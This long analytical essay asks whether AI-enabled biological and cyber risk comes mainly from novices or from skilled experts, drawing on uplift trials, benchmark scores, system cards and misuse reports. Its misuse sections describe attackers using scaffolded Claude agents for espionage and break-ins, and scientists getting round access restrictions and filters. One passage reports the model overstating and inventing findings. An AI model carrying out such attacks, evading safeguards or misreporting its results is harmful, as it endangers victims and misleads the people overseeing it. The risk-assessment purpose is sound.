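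Righetti's model partly supports each side. If experts and novices are equally likely to want mass death, as the head count assumes, novices already account for most of the risk. With Righetti's tenfold difference in intent between PhDs and graduates, experts account for most of it until AI becomes a good coach. The model also supports the timing argument, because PhDs start with a much higher chance of success and small improvements to it matter. If an early AI model raised PhDs' laboratory success from 20% to 25% and did nothing for anyone else, total risk would rise by about 17%, but a trial on novices would find no effect.

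If experts would do more harm per attempt, the shift of risk to novices could disappear. Righetti uses one death toll for all three groups, and suggests that future work could vary it. One reviewer expected biology PhDs to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates. In the AI scenario, PhDs would account for half of all expected deaths even if their epidemics killed only about five times as many people as other attackers' epidemics, and about 95% if they killed 100 times as many. So the model supports the claim that novices would start most of the epidemics after AI, but whether they would cause most of the deaths depends on how much deadlier experts' epidemics would be, which nobody has estimated carefully.

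Leaving out groups and states probably matters even more. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able today, so AI could make more difference to them, and describes the result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk. A model that included well-funded teams would have more highly capable people in it. Leaving out groups also excludes the strongest evidence on intent. Hadshar searched past cases for attackers who might have used a contagious agent if they could, and the only strong case was Aum Shinrikyo, which the model excludes because more than five people worked on its weapons.

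## Measured AI help to novices and to trained biologists

Righetti had to assume how much AI would help each group. Researchers have begun to measure that help, mostly among novices.

AI could raise the expected harm from attacks in three ways. It could bring more people to the level of skill at which a large attack becomes possible, which would raise the average chance of success. It could let the most capable people do more than anyone can now, which would mostly raise the harm each successful attack does. Or it could let people work faster with the skills they already have, which would allow them more attempts and leave others less time to notice, raising the chance that an attacker succeeds before giving up.

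AI developers' safety tests concentrate on the first two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists whose skills now limit the development of new kinds. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold, but judges that it has not crossed the higher one.

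Neither threshold covers speed, so a model can stay below the higher one while saving a skilled team a lot of time. In the April 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already give skilled teams "significant help" if any gain in productivity counts. The company meant a much larger change, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert.

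### Novices in the laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of AI help with laboratory biology between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, whose senior authors include Righetti, describes 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI. The developers' safety filters were off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

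The five tasks represented the general skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus involved does not cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

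The organisers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Righetti's scenario of a good AI coach assumes a gain of ten percentage points on similar work. From a base of 6.6%, that would multiply the success rate by about 2.5, which is just inside the interval. So the trial found no such gain but does not firmly exclude one. An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gain would have required about 160 people in each group, twice the actual number.

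AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

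These results support the barrier argument on the main point, because most beginners failed with or without AI, even though the trial supplied a stocked laboratory and split the work into separate, simplified tasks. But the organisers expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, and more than half of the internet group managed it alone. Anthropic saw something similar in a 2024 pilot with eight people. AI made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well on basic procedures (*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, 2025). This fits the claim by Jia and colleagues that "tacit knowledge" covers some skills people can pick up in weeks.

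The trial's results also depended on how well people used the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although much laboratory troubleshooting is visual. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so lack of use alone does not explain the small effect.

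Even a larger effect might change the overall risk only modestly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied success by five. They expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double in that case. This smaller increase makes sense if people who can do the laboratory work still face other barriers.

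### Wrong advice before the bench

The DNA assembly task looked at first like strong evidence that hands-on skill was the obstacle. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, choose a method, and carry out the assembly. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task, or 21% of the 56.

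In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used an unsuitable method. Of the 29 others, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

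Choosing the pieces takes no manual skill and happens entirely at a computer, where an AI model ought to be most useful, but mid-2025 models often gave wrong answers. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions much better.

They acknowledge that the 31 people who made a wrong choice might have failed at the bench anyway. Those people were probably also less skilled than the other 29, since choosing correctly takes skill, so a 41% success rate is probably too high for all 60. If all 60 had received correct advice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task, a third of the AI group instead of a sixth. The effect of better advice would probably be smaller than that, and finishing this task was only one of three requirements for the main measure.

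### The Virology Capabilities Test

Models had already outscored experts on written tests before the trial began. The best known of these tests is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical virology, mostly about why an experiment went wrong, and leaves out overtly hazardous material. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. An answer counts only if it includes every correct option, so a low score does not mean that the experts knew little.

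| Who took the test | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 2025 | 22.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | Spring 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 56%, or 59% on an updated version |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% on the updated version |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert who had taken the test, according to SecureBio. Anthropic's scores hardly moved between April and September 2026, so the test may no longer separate the best models well.

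The models in the Active Site trial included o3, which had scored twice the experts' average on the test, but access to the models made little measurable difference to participants. The trial's researchers suggest one reason is that experts write the test's questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details matter, recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

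Other research also shows the difference between computer work and bench work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chan et al., February 2026) tested novices on biology tasks that need only a computer. The sample was small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions over two months, and 47 people who could program took on the longer tasks, usually one each. Chan and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong.

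Chan and colleagues describe two earlier planning studies, an OpenAI study of 100 people and a RAND exercise, both published in 2024. In both, people with access to the models of the time did not do statistically significantly better than people with only the internet. In Anthropic's later planning trials, people with Claude 4 models scored much higher than people with only the internet and made far fewer critical errors.

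### Trained biologists

Most of the published evidence about trained people comes from Anthropic's system cards, and nearly all of it concerns written work rather than laboratory work. For Mythos Preview, the company gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult, published laboratory procedure. Graders checked the plans for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

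The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, made 6.6. The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better plans than the six biologists who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan. Groups this small give noisy results. Users of the still older Opus 4.5 made fewer errors (5.6) than users of Opus 4.6, although they had an extra day in which to fit their 16 hours.

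Anthropic also ran the model without a biologist, and it averaged 4.0 errors over five attempts. On average, then, biologists with doctorates added nothing to what the model could do alone. But the best plan by a biologist with the model had two errors, while the model alone made at least three in every attempt. One person's result is weak evidence that the most able users get more out of a model than the average suggests.

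Ten other biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a hypothetical catastrophe, and graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Experts in virology and biological defence, using the same model, regularly produced plans that they considered largely feasible. Anthropic describes the model as a "force-multiplier" for people who are already capable. But it also assumes that such experts can find credible plans unaided, and nobody tested them without the model, so their results are better evidence of their own ability than of how much the model helped.

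Two later exercises compared specialists with generalists on a defensive task, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports on six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI models. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility.

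The company repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five biologists. This time, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the others', and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was in noticing small technical problems the model had not mentioned, such as that several of the proposed genetic defences might interfere with one another.

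With five or six teams, one unusually good biologist can change the result. Both exercises also gave everyone the model, so they cannot measure uplift in the usual sense. They suggest that a trained biologist with AI can come close to a specialist's work on paper. If the same were true of harmful work, the number of people at a specialist's level could grow many times over, even if no beginners reached it. This would be the first kind of change, in which more people reach a dangerous level.

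The evidence that AI takes the most capable people beyond their present limits is weaker. The biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4, the score for rare insights that few experts could provide. Testers complained that Mythos 5.1 seldom produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design. One of three chemistry experts gave it 0, while the other two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

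In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic judged that AI might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. One of the model's attempts at a computer-based design problem beat the best design from 57 skilled people. Chan and colleagues note that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish with laboratory confirmation.

The largest measured gains are in speed, but the measurements are rough. Graders in the June exercise estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The teams took 16 hours, or two working days, which suggests a speed-up of about 36 times. No team did the work without AI, so this figure rests on the graders' judgement. Planning is also only part of any project. If it takes a fifth of the total time, a tool that made it instantaneous would shorten the project by only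 a fifth, because other steps, such as growing cells, would take just as long.

Faster planning still matters if it reduces the number of failed experiments, since each failure can set the work back by weeks. The six days that beginners saved when growing cells may be an example, but no published trial appears to have measured whether AI saves trained biologists time in the lab. Chan and colleagues describe an AI system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. This showed that the help works, but not how the same researchers would have done without it.

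### Why so few trials include experts

Developers began with novices because their main worry was that AI would let many more people make a known weapon. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that its biological evaluations concentrated on help to non-experts. Even trials with novices were rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic, with groups of eight to ten people. OpenAI had run its 2024 study on an older model.

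Laboratory trials are slow and expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people full-time for more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR argues that money is less of an obstacle than people assume, since one of the leading written tests cost $2.9 million to make. Time may be the greater difficulty, because developers released several new generations of models while the trial was being prepared, run and analysed. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its assessment.

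Measuring AI's help to experts poses a further statistical problem, because the gains that matter among them are small. Suppose AI raised biologists' chance of completing some difficult task from 20% to 25%. A trial would need about 1,100 biologists in each group, each working for months, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Few fields could spare that many specialists. An easier task would not solve the problem, since most experts would complete it with or without AI. A realistic test of whether AI takes experts beyond their present limits would also require them to do something dangerous that nobody has done before, which no responsible researcher would attempt. Researchers therefore compromise by using paper exercises and harmless substitutes.

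### Relative and absolute uplift

People who disagree about who gains most from AI are often using different measures. Relative uplift is the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it, and absolute uplift is the difference between the two rates. The two measures differ widely in the trials of novices.

| Task for novices | Internet only | With AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
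|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology tasks on a computer | about 5% | about 17% | 3.4 times (4.16 as reported) | 12 points |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 times | 13.5 points |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 times | −1.4 points |

The computer tasks had by far the largest ratio, but the absolute gain from AI was slightly larger for growing cells. People who start with a low success rate can show larger ratios, because someone who already succeeds half the time can at most double that rate. Comparing experts and novices by relative uplift alone therefore almost guarantees that the experts' gain will look small.

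There is also some direct evidence that experts gain least. Several of Anthropic's testers independently concluded that Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least. The median score of 2 also corresponds to a tool that saves time more than it provides new abilities. One tester suggested instead that people may overrate the model outside their own field because they cannot see its mistakes there.

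In chemistry tests, by contrast, Mythos 5 gave more help to users with more expertise and more skill in prompting it. Users of Mythos 5.1 who knew enough to challenge its recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, which included figures that turned out to be guesses and quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. Other users carried the errors forward. Transformer reported that in earlier tests by Google and Anthropic, models sped up experts' research but confused novices.

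Much of this conflict disappears if expertise combines general scientific skill, which lets a person ask a precise question and recognise a bad answer, with knowledge of the particular field, which a model can often supply. On this view, the people who gain most have the scientific skill but lack the field knowledge, as the generalist biologists did in the crop exercise. Chan and colleagues similarly expect people with basic university training to gain more than complete novices, and experts in neighbouring fields to use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In the Active Site trial, prior biology experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped people grow cells, but all the participants were close to beginners, so the trial could hardly test the idea.

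Even if experts gain less in relative terms, their gain may add more expected harm. With Righetti's figures for attempts and for the other barriers, raising biology PhDs' laboratory success from 20% to 25% adds about as many epidemics as raising science graduates' success from 1% to 1.8%. A relative gain of a quarter among the PhDs therefore matches one of about three-quarters among the graduates. Chan and colleagues make the same argument about states and similarly equipped groups, but it depends on such groups existing and wanting a biological weapon, which uplift trials cannot test.

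Safeguards may widen the difference. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 usually answered sensitive questions with general concepts and research directions while withholding practical detail. It judged that this probably limits what novices can do with the model, but that experienced people may still benefit because they can supply the detail themselves. Its tests did not measure how much they would benefit.

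## What records of real AI misuse show about capable attackers

Uplift trials measure how much AI helps volunteers who mean no harm. AI developers can also observe some of the people who do mean harm, by examining what users ask their models to do. They can see cyberattacks most clearly, because a hacker does nearly all the work at a computer, often with the model carrying out the steps, whereas a biologist has to move to a laboratory that the developer cannot see.

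### A year of banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify the user's actions under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a three-part risk score from 0 to 100.

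| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear harmful intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, efforts to hide |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and use of tools that let it act by itself |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences of the AI's involvement |

Risk analysts usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any one of them is missing. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so an account with no points for threat can still score 65. They wanted investigators to notice cases such as an inexperienced user who builds a working attack tool by accident. They acknowledge that the score shows how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so it is not an estimate of expected harm. The highest possible score is also only about twice the average of 46.8,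 while the sizes of data breaches differ by factors of millions.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months. More than half of all accounts in the second period scored medium, so at most about 6% scored higher. The rise therefore came mostly from accounts that scored medium but would earlier have scored low.

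Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scoring rule could also explain some of it if more people in the second period used tools that let the model act by itself. That effect is probably small, because users of chat, programming agents and direct software connections had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

Changes in what people asked for are better evidence that behaviour changed. Requests for help with phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get into a system, fell by 8.6%, while some kinds of work inside networks the attacker had already entered became more common. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the same study, this work used to require technical knowledge, and AI can now do it for less skilled people. But only 54 of the 832 users used AI to move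 deeper into a network, and their average score was about ten points higher than everyone else's.

### How much skill mattered

To test whether the most skilled users posed the most risk, Guru and colleagues removed the points for technical skill from the score and compared skill with what remained. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). The number of techniques a person used was an equally weak guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

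A correlation of 0.28 still means that skilled people are overrepresented among the riskiest users. If skill and the rest of the score both followed bell curves, about a fifth of the riskiest tenth of accounts would also be in the most skilled tenth, twice what chance would produce. But a defender who watched only the most skilled tenth would miss the other four-fifths of the riskiest accounts.

The true correlation could be stronger than 0.28, because Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and tool use, and any grading errors would weaken the measured correlation. The score also measures how much the model contributed, so an expert who does most of an attack unaided and asks the model for one small thing may score low, however dangerous the attack. The correlation is therefore better evidence of whom AI assists than of who does the most damage. It suggests that AI assistance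 reached people at every skill level and went slightly more to the skilled.

The sample also includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, and skilled hackers, like capable killers, are probably harder to catch. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people misusing a model are highly skilled, and that the company catches half of the others but only a tenth of the skilled. Its records would contain 475 ordinary users and 5 skilled ones, so skilled people would appear to make up about 1% of misusers instead of 5%. The sample could instead overstate the share of skilled users, because Guru and colleagues needed accounts with plenty of detail. People who used other companies' models, or ran a model on their own computers, do not appear in the records.

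### The campaign that scored 100

One campaign received the maximum score. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

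The group's methods were ordinary. It relied mostly on freely available security tools and wrote its own software mainly to connect them to the model. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk users had used a similar number and several low-risk users had used more. They concluded that the group stood out for its scaffolding, the software that divides a job into tasks for a model, passes results from one task to the next and lets the model act on them.

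Outside experts doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic said. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, described it as a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions, and thought existing automation could have achieved similar efficiencies. Anthropic's own account partly supports this view, since Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, considered the attacks "trivial" but was alarmed that the AI organised them itself.

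The contrast between 30 techniques and a score of 100 makes this case look like stronger evidence about skill than it is. Anthropic described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so it was capable before it used Claude. The campaign shows that a capable group can look ordinary on a list of techniques, but whether an ordinary person could have run it remains unknown and depends on whether others can obtain similar scaffolding without building it.

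### Why credentials stop being a good count

Sharkey and Montague estimated how many Americans are able to misuse viral genomes by starting from people with degrees and laboratory access. If the most dangerous hackers differ from the others mainly in how they organise AI agents, no similar starting point exists, because no degree certifies that skill. Thousands of people can also copy one person's scaffolding, so the number of capable hackers could then grow in weeks without anyone becoming better at hacking.

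In the example of five barriers, the capable 1% of attackers supply 96% of those who get through. If AI raised everyone else's pass rate at each barrier from 19.3% to 50% and did nothing for the capable 1%, the share of attackers who pass all five would rise from 0.62% to 3.7%, and the capable 1% would supply only 16% of those who get through.

A few people could still account for most of the risk after such a change, but they would be different people. A copied tool does not supply persistence, money or a willingness to do serious harm, so two people with the same scaffolding may differ greatly in which targets they choose and how long they keep trying. The tail argument would still hold in a weaker form, in which defenders could no longer identify the most dangerous people in advance by their training.

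This reasoning applies much less to biology, because scaffolding can run hacking software but cannot grow cells for someone who has no laboratory.

### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes a stronger claim in one of its headings, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It argues that the way of working Anthropic documented in November 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, partly because anyone can now download similar scaffolding. It adds that criminal groups and states now have the same advanced capabilities and differ mainly in intent.

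The cases cover December 2025 to August 2026. The table sets several of them beside the espionage campaign of 2025.

| Who was behind it | Reach |
|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group (2025) | About 30 organisations targeted, a handful entered |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations tracked, at least 14 entered |
| Chinese-speaking group in which two operators were undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted, data taken from at least two |
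| Suspected affiliate of a criminal data-theft collective | One software company entered, and data taken from about 200 of its customers |
| Operators whom Anthropic links to Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted, email taken from at least eight |

The activist is the best example for Anthropic's claim. One person broke into more organisations than the state-sponsored group did, and built a search engine for finding members of a political movement in stolen personal data. The comparison is rough, since the activist's targets included political parties, media and think tanks, which are probably easier to break into than large technology companies.

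None of the cases shows how the same people would have done without AI. Anthropic judges uplift by an operation's speed, scale and depth, without the comparison group a controlled trial would have. It also knows more about what users asked for than about their backgrounds. The activist may already have been a good programmer. The two undergraduates were studying computing and communications, and one had interned at a security company, so they were inexperienced but had some training. Anthropic chose the cases as the most notable and novel it had found, and says they are not typical misuse.

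The cases do show that AI has made attacks cheaper. Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that models now do work that once required a team. A criminal would lose money on an attack that costs $20,000 in skilled labour and brings in $5,000. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the same attack becomes profitable. The headline of Shao (2026), *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, describes this effect. Lower costs add many moderate attacks without making the largest ones any larger, which fits the rise in medium-risk accounts.

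Anthropic also warns against measuring harm by autonomy. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step. If that pattern holds, counting autonomous attacks would miss much of the worst damage, and determined people would still matter more than the software they use. However, the cases cover only what attackers did with Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of unauthorised copying of a model's abilities, so the record cannot show how much more those models would help attackers.

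Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to work on guided weapons. Like the people in the other weapons-development cases, its members already had relevant expertise and hardware. They test-fired a rocket, which appears to have failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that they put a working weapon into use. Here AI seems to have helped people who were already capable, but they needed physical equipment as well as software.

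### Trained biologists

Anthropic's five biology cases also involve trained people, all of whom circumvented the company's restrictions on who may use its models. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

In the first case, a group asked for help with a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and lasting joint pain. The work was to take place at a military research institute, and Anthropic's filters blocked the request. A second researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. A third used Claude to write, in about an hour, an entire grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The other two researchers worked on toxins, one mainly to find new medicines and the other as part of a national research programme.

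The help varied widely. The bird flu researcher had access only to weaker models, which Anthropic judged gave mostly clerical help with analysis and study design. Claude contributed more to the grant application on smallpox-like viruses, supplying the central hypothesis and the experimental design, but the proposed work aimed to weaken a virus. In the toxin cases, Anthropic's filters allowed most of the work because the company had designed them to keep known weapons of mass killing away from novices. Such filters can do little about experts working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users.

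Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University quoted in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), objects that the pathogens in these cases already threaten public health in parts of the world, so studying them is "not suspicious on its own". A military institute does not imply a weapons programme either, since the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. Koblentz accepts that evading access controls could be a sign of secrecy, but thinks it could equally reflect scientists who want the best tools for their careers. A second, unnamed expert calls the cases "compatible with legitimate researchers" getting round regional blocks.

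In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who called the cases "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

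Koblentz's objection is persuasive about the five cases, so they cannot count as evidence of capable people who want to cause mass harm. They do show that trained scientists doing hazardous work value AI enough to go to some trouble to get it, which a trial on novices cannot show. But the cases record requests and documents, and Anthropic could see little of what happened in the laboratories.

Koblentz would tell weapons work from ordinary research by looking at a scientist's publications, the institution's connections and funding, and any other evidence of a weapons programme in that country. Most of that information is not in an AI company's records, and even the scientists may not have it. Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive.

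## Whether evidence about typical attackers can bound the worst case

Most of the evidence so far, including databases of past attacks, uplift trials and records of AI misuse, describes people who are not exceptionally dangerous. The barrier argument depends on this evidence also showing that the worst attacks by exceptional people are either extremely unlikely or less harmful than they sound. Years without a major attack, trial averages and expert forecasts cannot show this on their own. Some other kinds of evidence can, but researchers have collected little of it.

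### Years without an attack

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, and sceptics reasonably treat this as a sign that doing so is hard. Statisticians have a simple rule for how much an empty record can show. If an event has the same chance p of happening every year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so long a quiet period would have only a 5% chance of occurring. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

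95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without a disaster as proof of safety. It advises using the rule when n is above 30.

Thirty years without such an event are consistent with a rate of up to 10% a year, and ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300, far longer than any record we have. If the event would kill a million people, a 1% annual chance amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year.

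The record is also weak evidence for choosing between the estimates that people disagree about. Righetti puts the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 0.15% today and 1.05% if AI becomes a good coach. The chance of 30 years without such an epidemic is about 96% at the first rate and 73% at the second, so a record that long would favour the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1.

The rule also requires a constant rate. If AI has raised the rate, only the years since the increase count towards n, and there have been very few.

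Historians of war have argued over a similar question. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years. Wars that killed more than five million people came an average of 93 years apart, so the previous 60 years without one were weak evidence that the world had become more peaceful. If such wars happen at random at that average rate, the chance of 60 years without one is about 52%. Cirillo and Taleb add that the data do not show that the world has become less peaceful either. In *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting research, Cirillo writes that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". That goes slightly too far, since 60 years without such a war would be strong evidence against a rate of one per decade.

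Defenders of the barrier argument can reply that an upper bound is not an estimate. People who have seen 30 years without an event should not conclude that the yearly risk is 10%, because they usually know other things about how hard the event is to bring about. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining that knowledge with the empty record, advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations.

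A simple version of this method starts by treating low rates as more plausible than high ones. If the expected rate is one event in b years at the start, it falls to one in b + n years after n years without an event.

| Starting average | After 30 quiet years | After 100 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| 1% a year | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.3% a year | 0.28% | 0.23% |

The years without an engineered epidemic greatly reduce the highest estimate and hardly change the lowest. They are good evidence that such an epidemic isn't imminent, but they do little to settle whether the chance is 0.3% or 1%. At that level the estimate depends almost entirely on the starting belief, which people base on other evidence, often about typical attackers.

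Another problem is that multiplying several upper bounds compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose that testers have tried each of two independent steps 100 times and never succeeded. Each step has an upper bound of 3%, and multiplying the two gives 0.09%. But the two rates are unlikely to both be that high. If all possible rates are treated as equally likely before testing, the 95% bound on the combined chance is about 0.04%. Multiplying the bounds therefore exaggerates the risk, whereas treating varied attackers as identical, as in the five-barrier example, understates it.

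### What a trial's average leaves out

Suppose that one person in a thousand is far more capable than everyone else. The chance that a random sample of 150 people includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.999^150 ≈ 14%

A trial would need about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of including someone exceptional. The Active Site trial had 153 participants and deliberately recruited beginners, which made it even less likely to include such a person.

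One exceptionally capable person would also have little effect on a trial's result, since a single extra success among 150 people raises the success rate by less than one percentage point. An average of 5% could mean that everyone has a 5% chance, or that one person in a thousand has a 90% chance and the rest have 4.9%. No trial of ordinary size could distinguish these cases, although the exceptional person would matter a great deal when estimating who gets past a series of barriers.

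The trials still measure how much AI helps novices, which is the right quantity for anyone who worries about Amodei's disturbed loner. They give almost no information about how much AI helps a capable actor.

Averages of harm have a related problem. Suppose that 999 attacks in every 1,000 kill five people and the other one kills 10,000. The true average is about 15 deaths. A researcher who collects 100 attacks has a 90% chance of finding none of the large ones and reporting an average of five. Otherwise the sample includes at least one large attack, and the average is about 105 or more. The errors cancel across many samples, but any one sample will probably give an average that is much too low. The same thing happens with any heavy tail, because most small samples miss the rare events.

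### The shadow mean

Cirillo and Taleb try to correct for the events that a record has missed. They fit a curve to the large events and calculate the average from that curve. They call this average the shadow mean because it isn't directly visible in the data.

Cirillo and Taleb first scaled past death tolls to today's world population, so that a war that killed 1% of humanity in the year 800 counted as if it had killed 1% of humanity today. The curve for large wars had a tail exponent of about 0.63, which implies an infinite average, but no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore transformed the data so that the ceiling, 7.2 billion people in 2015, moved to infinity, fitted the curve to the transformed numbers, and then reversed the transformation. This makes the average finite and hardly changes the figures for recorded wars, which were all well below the ceiling.

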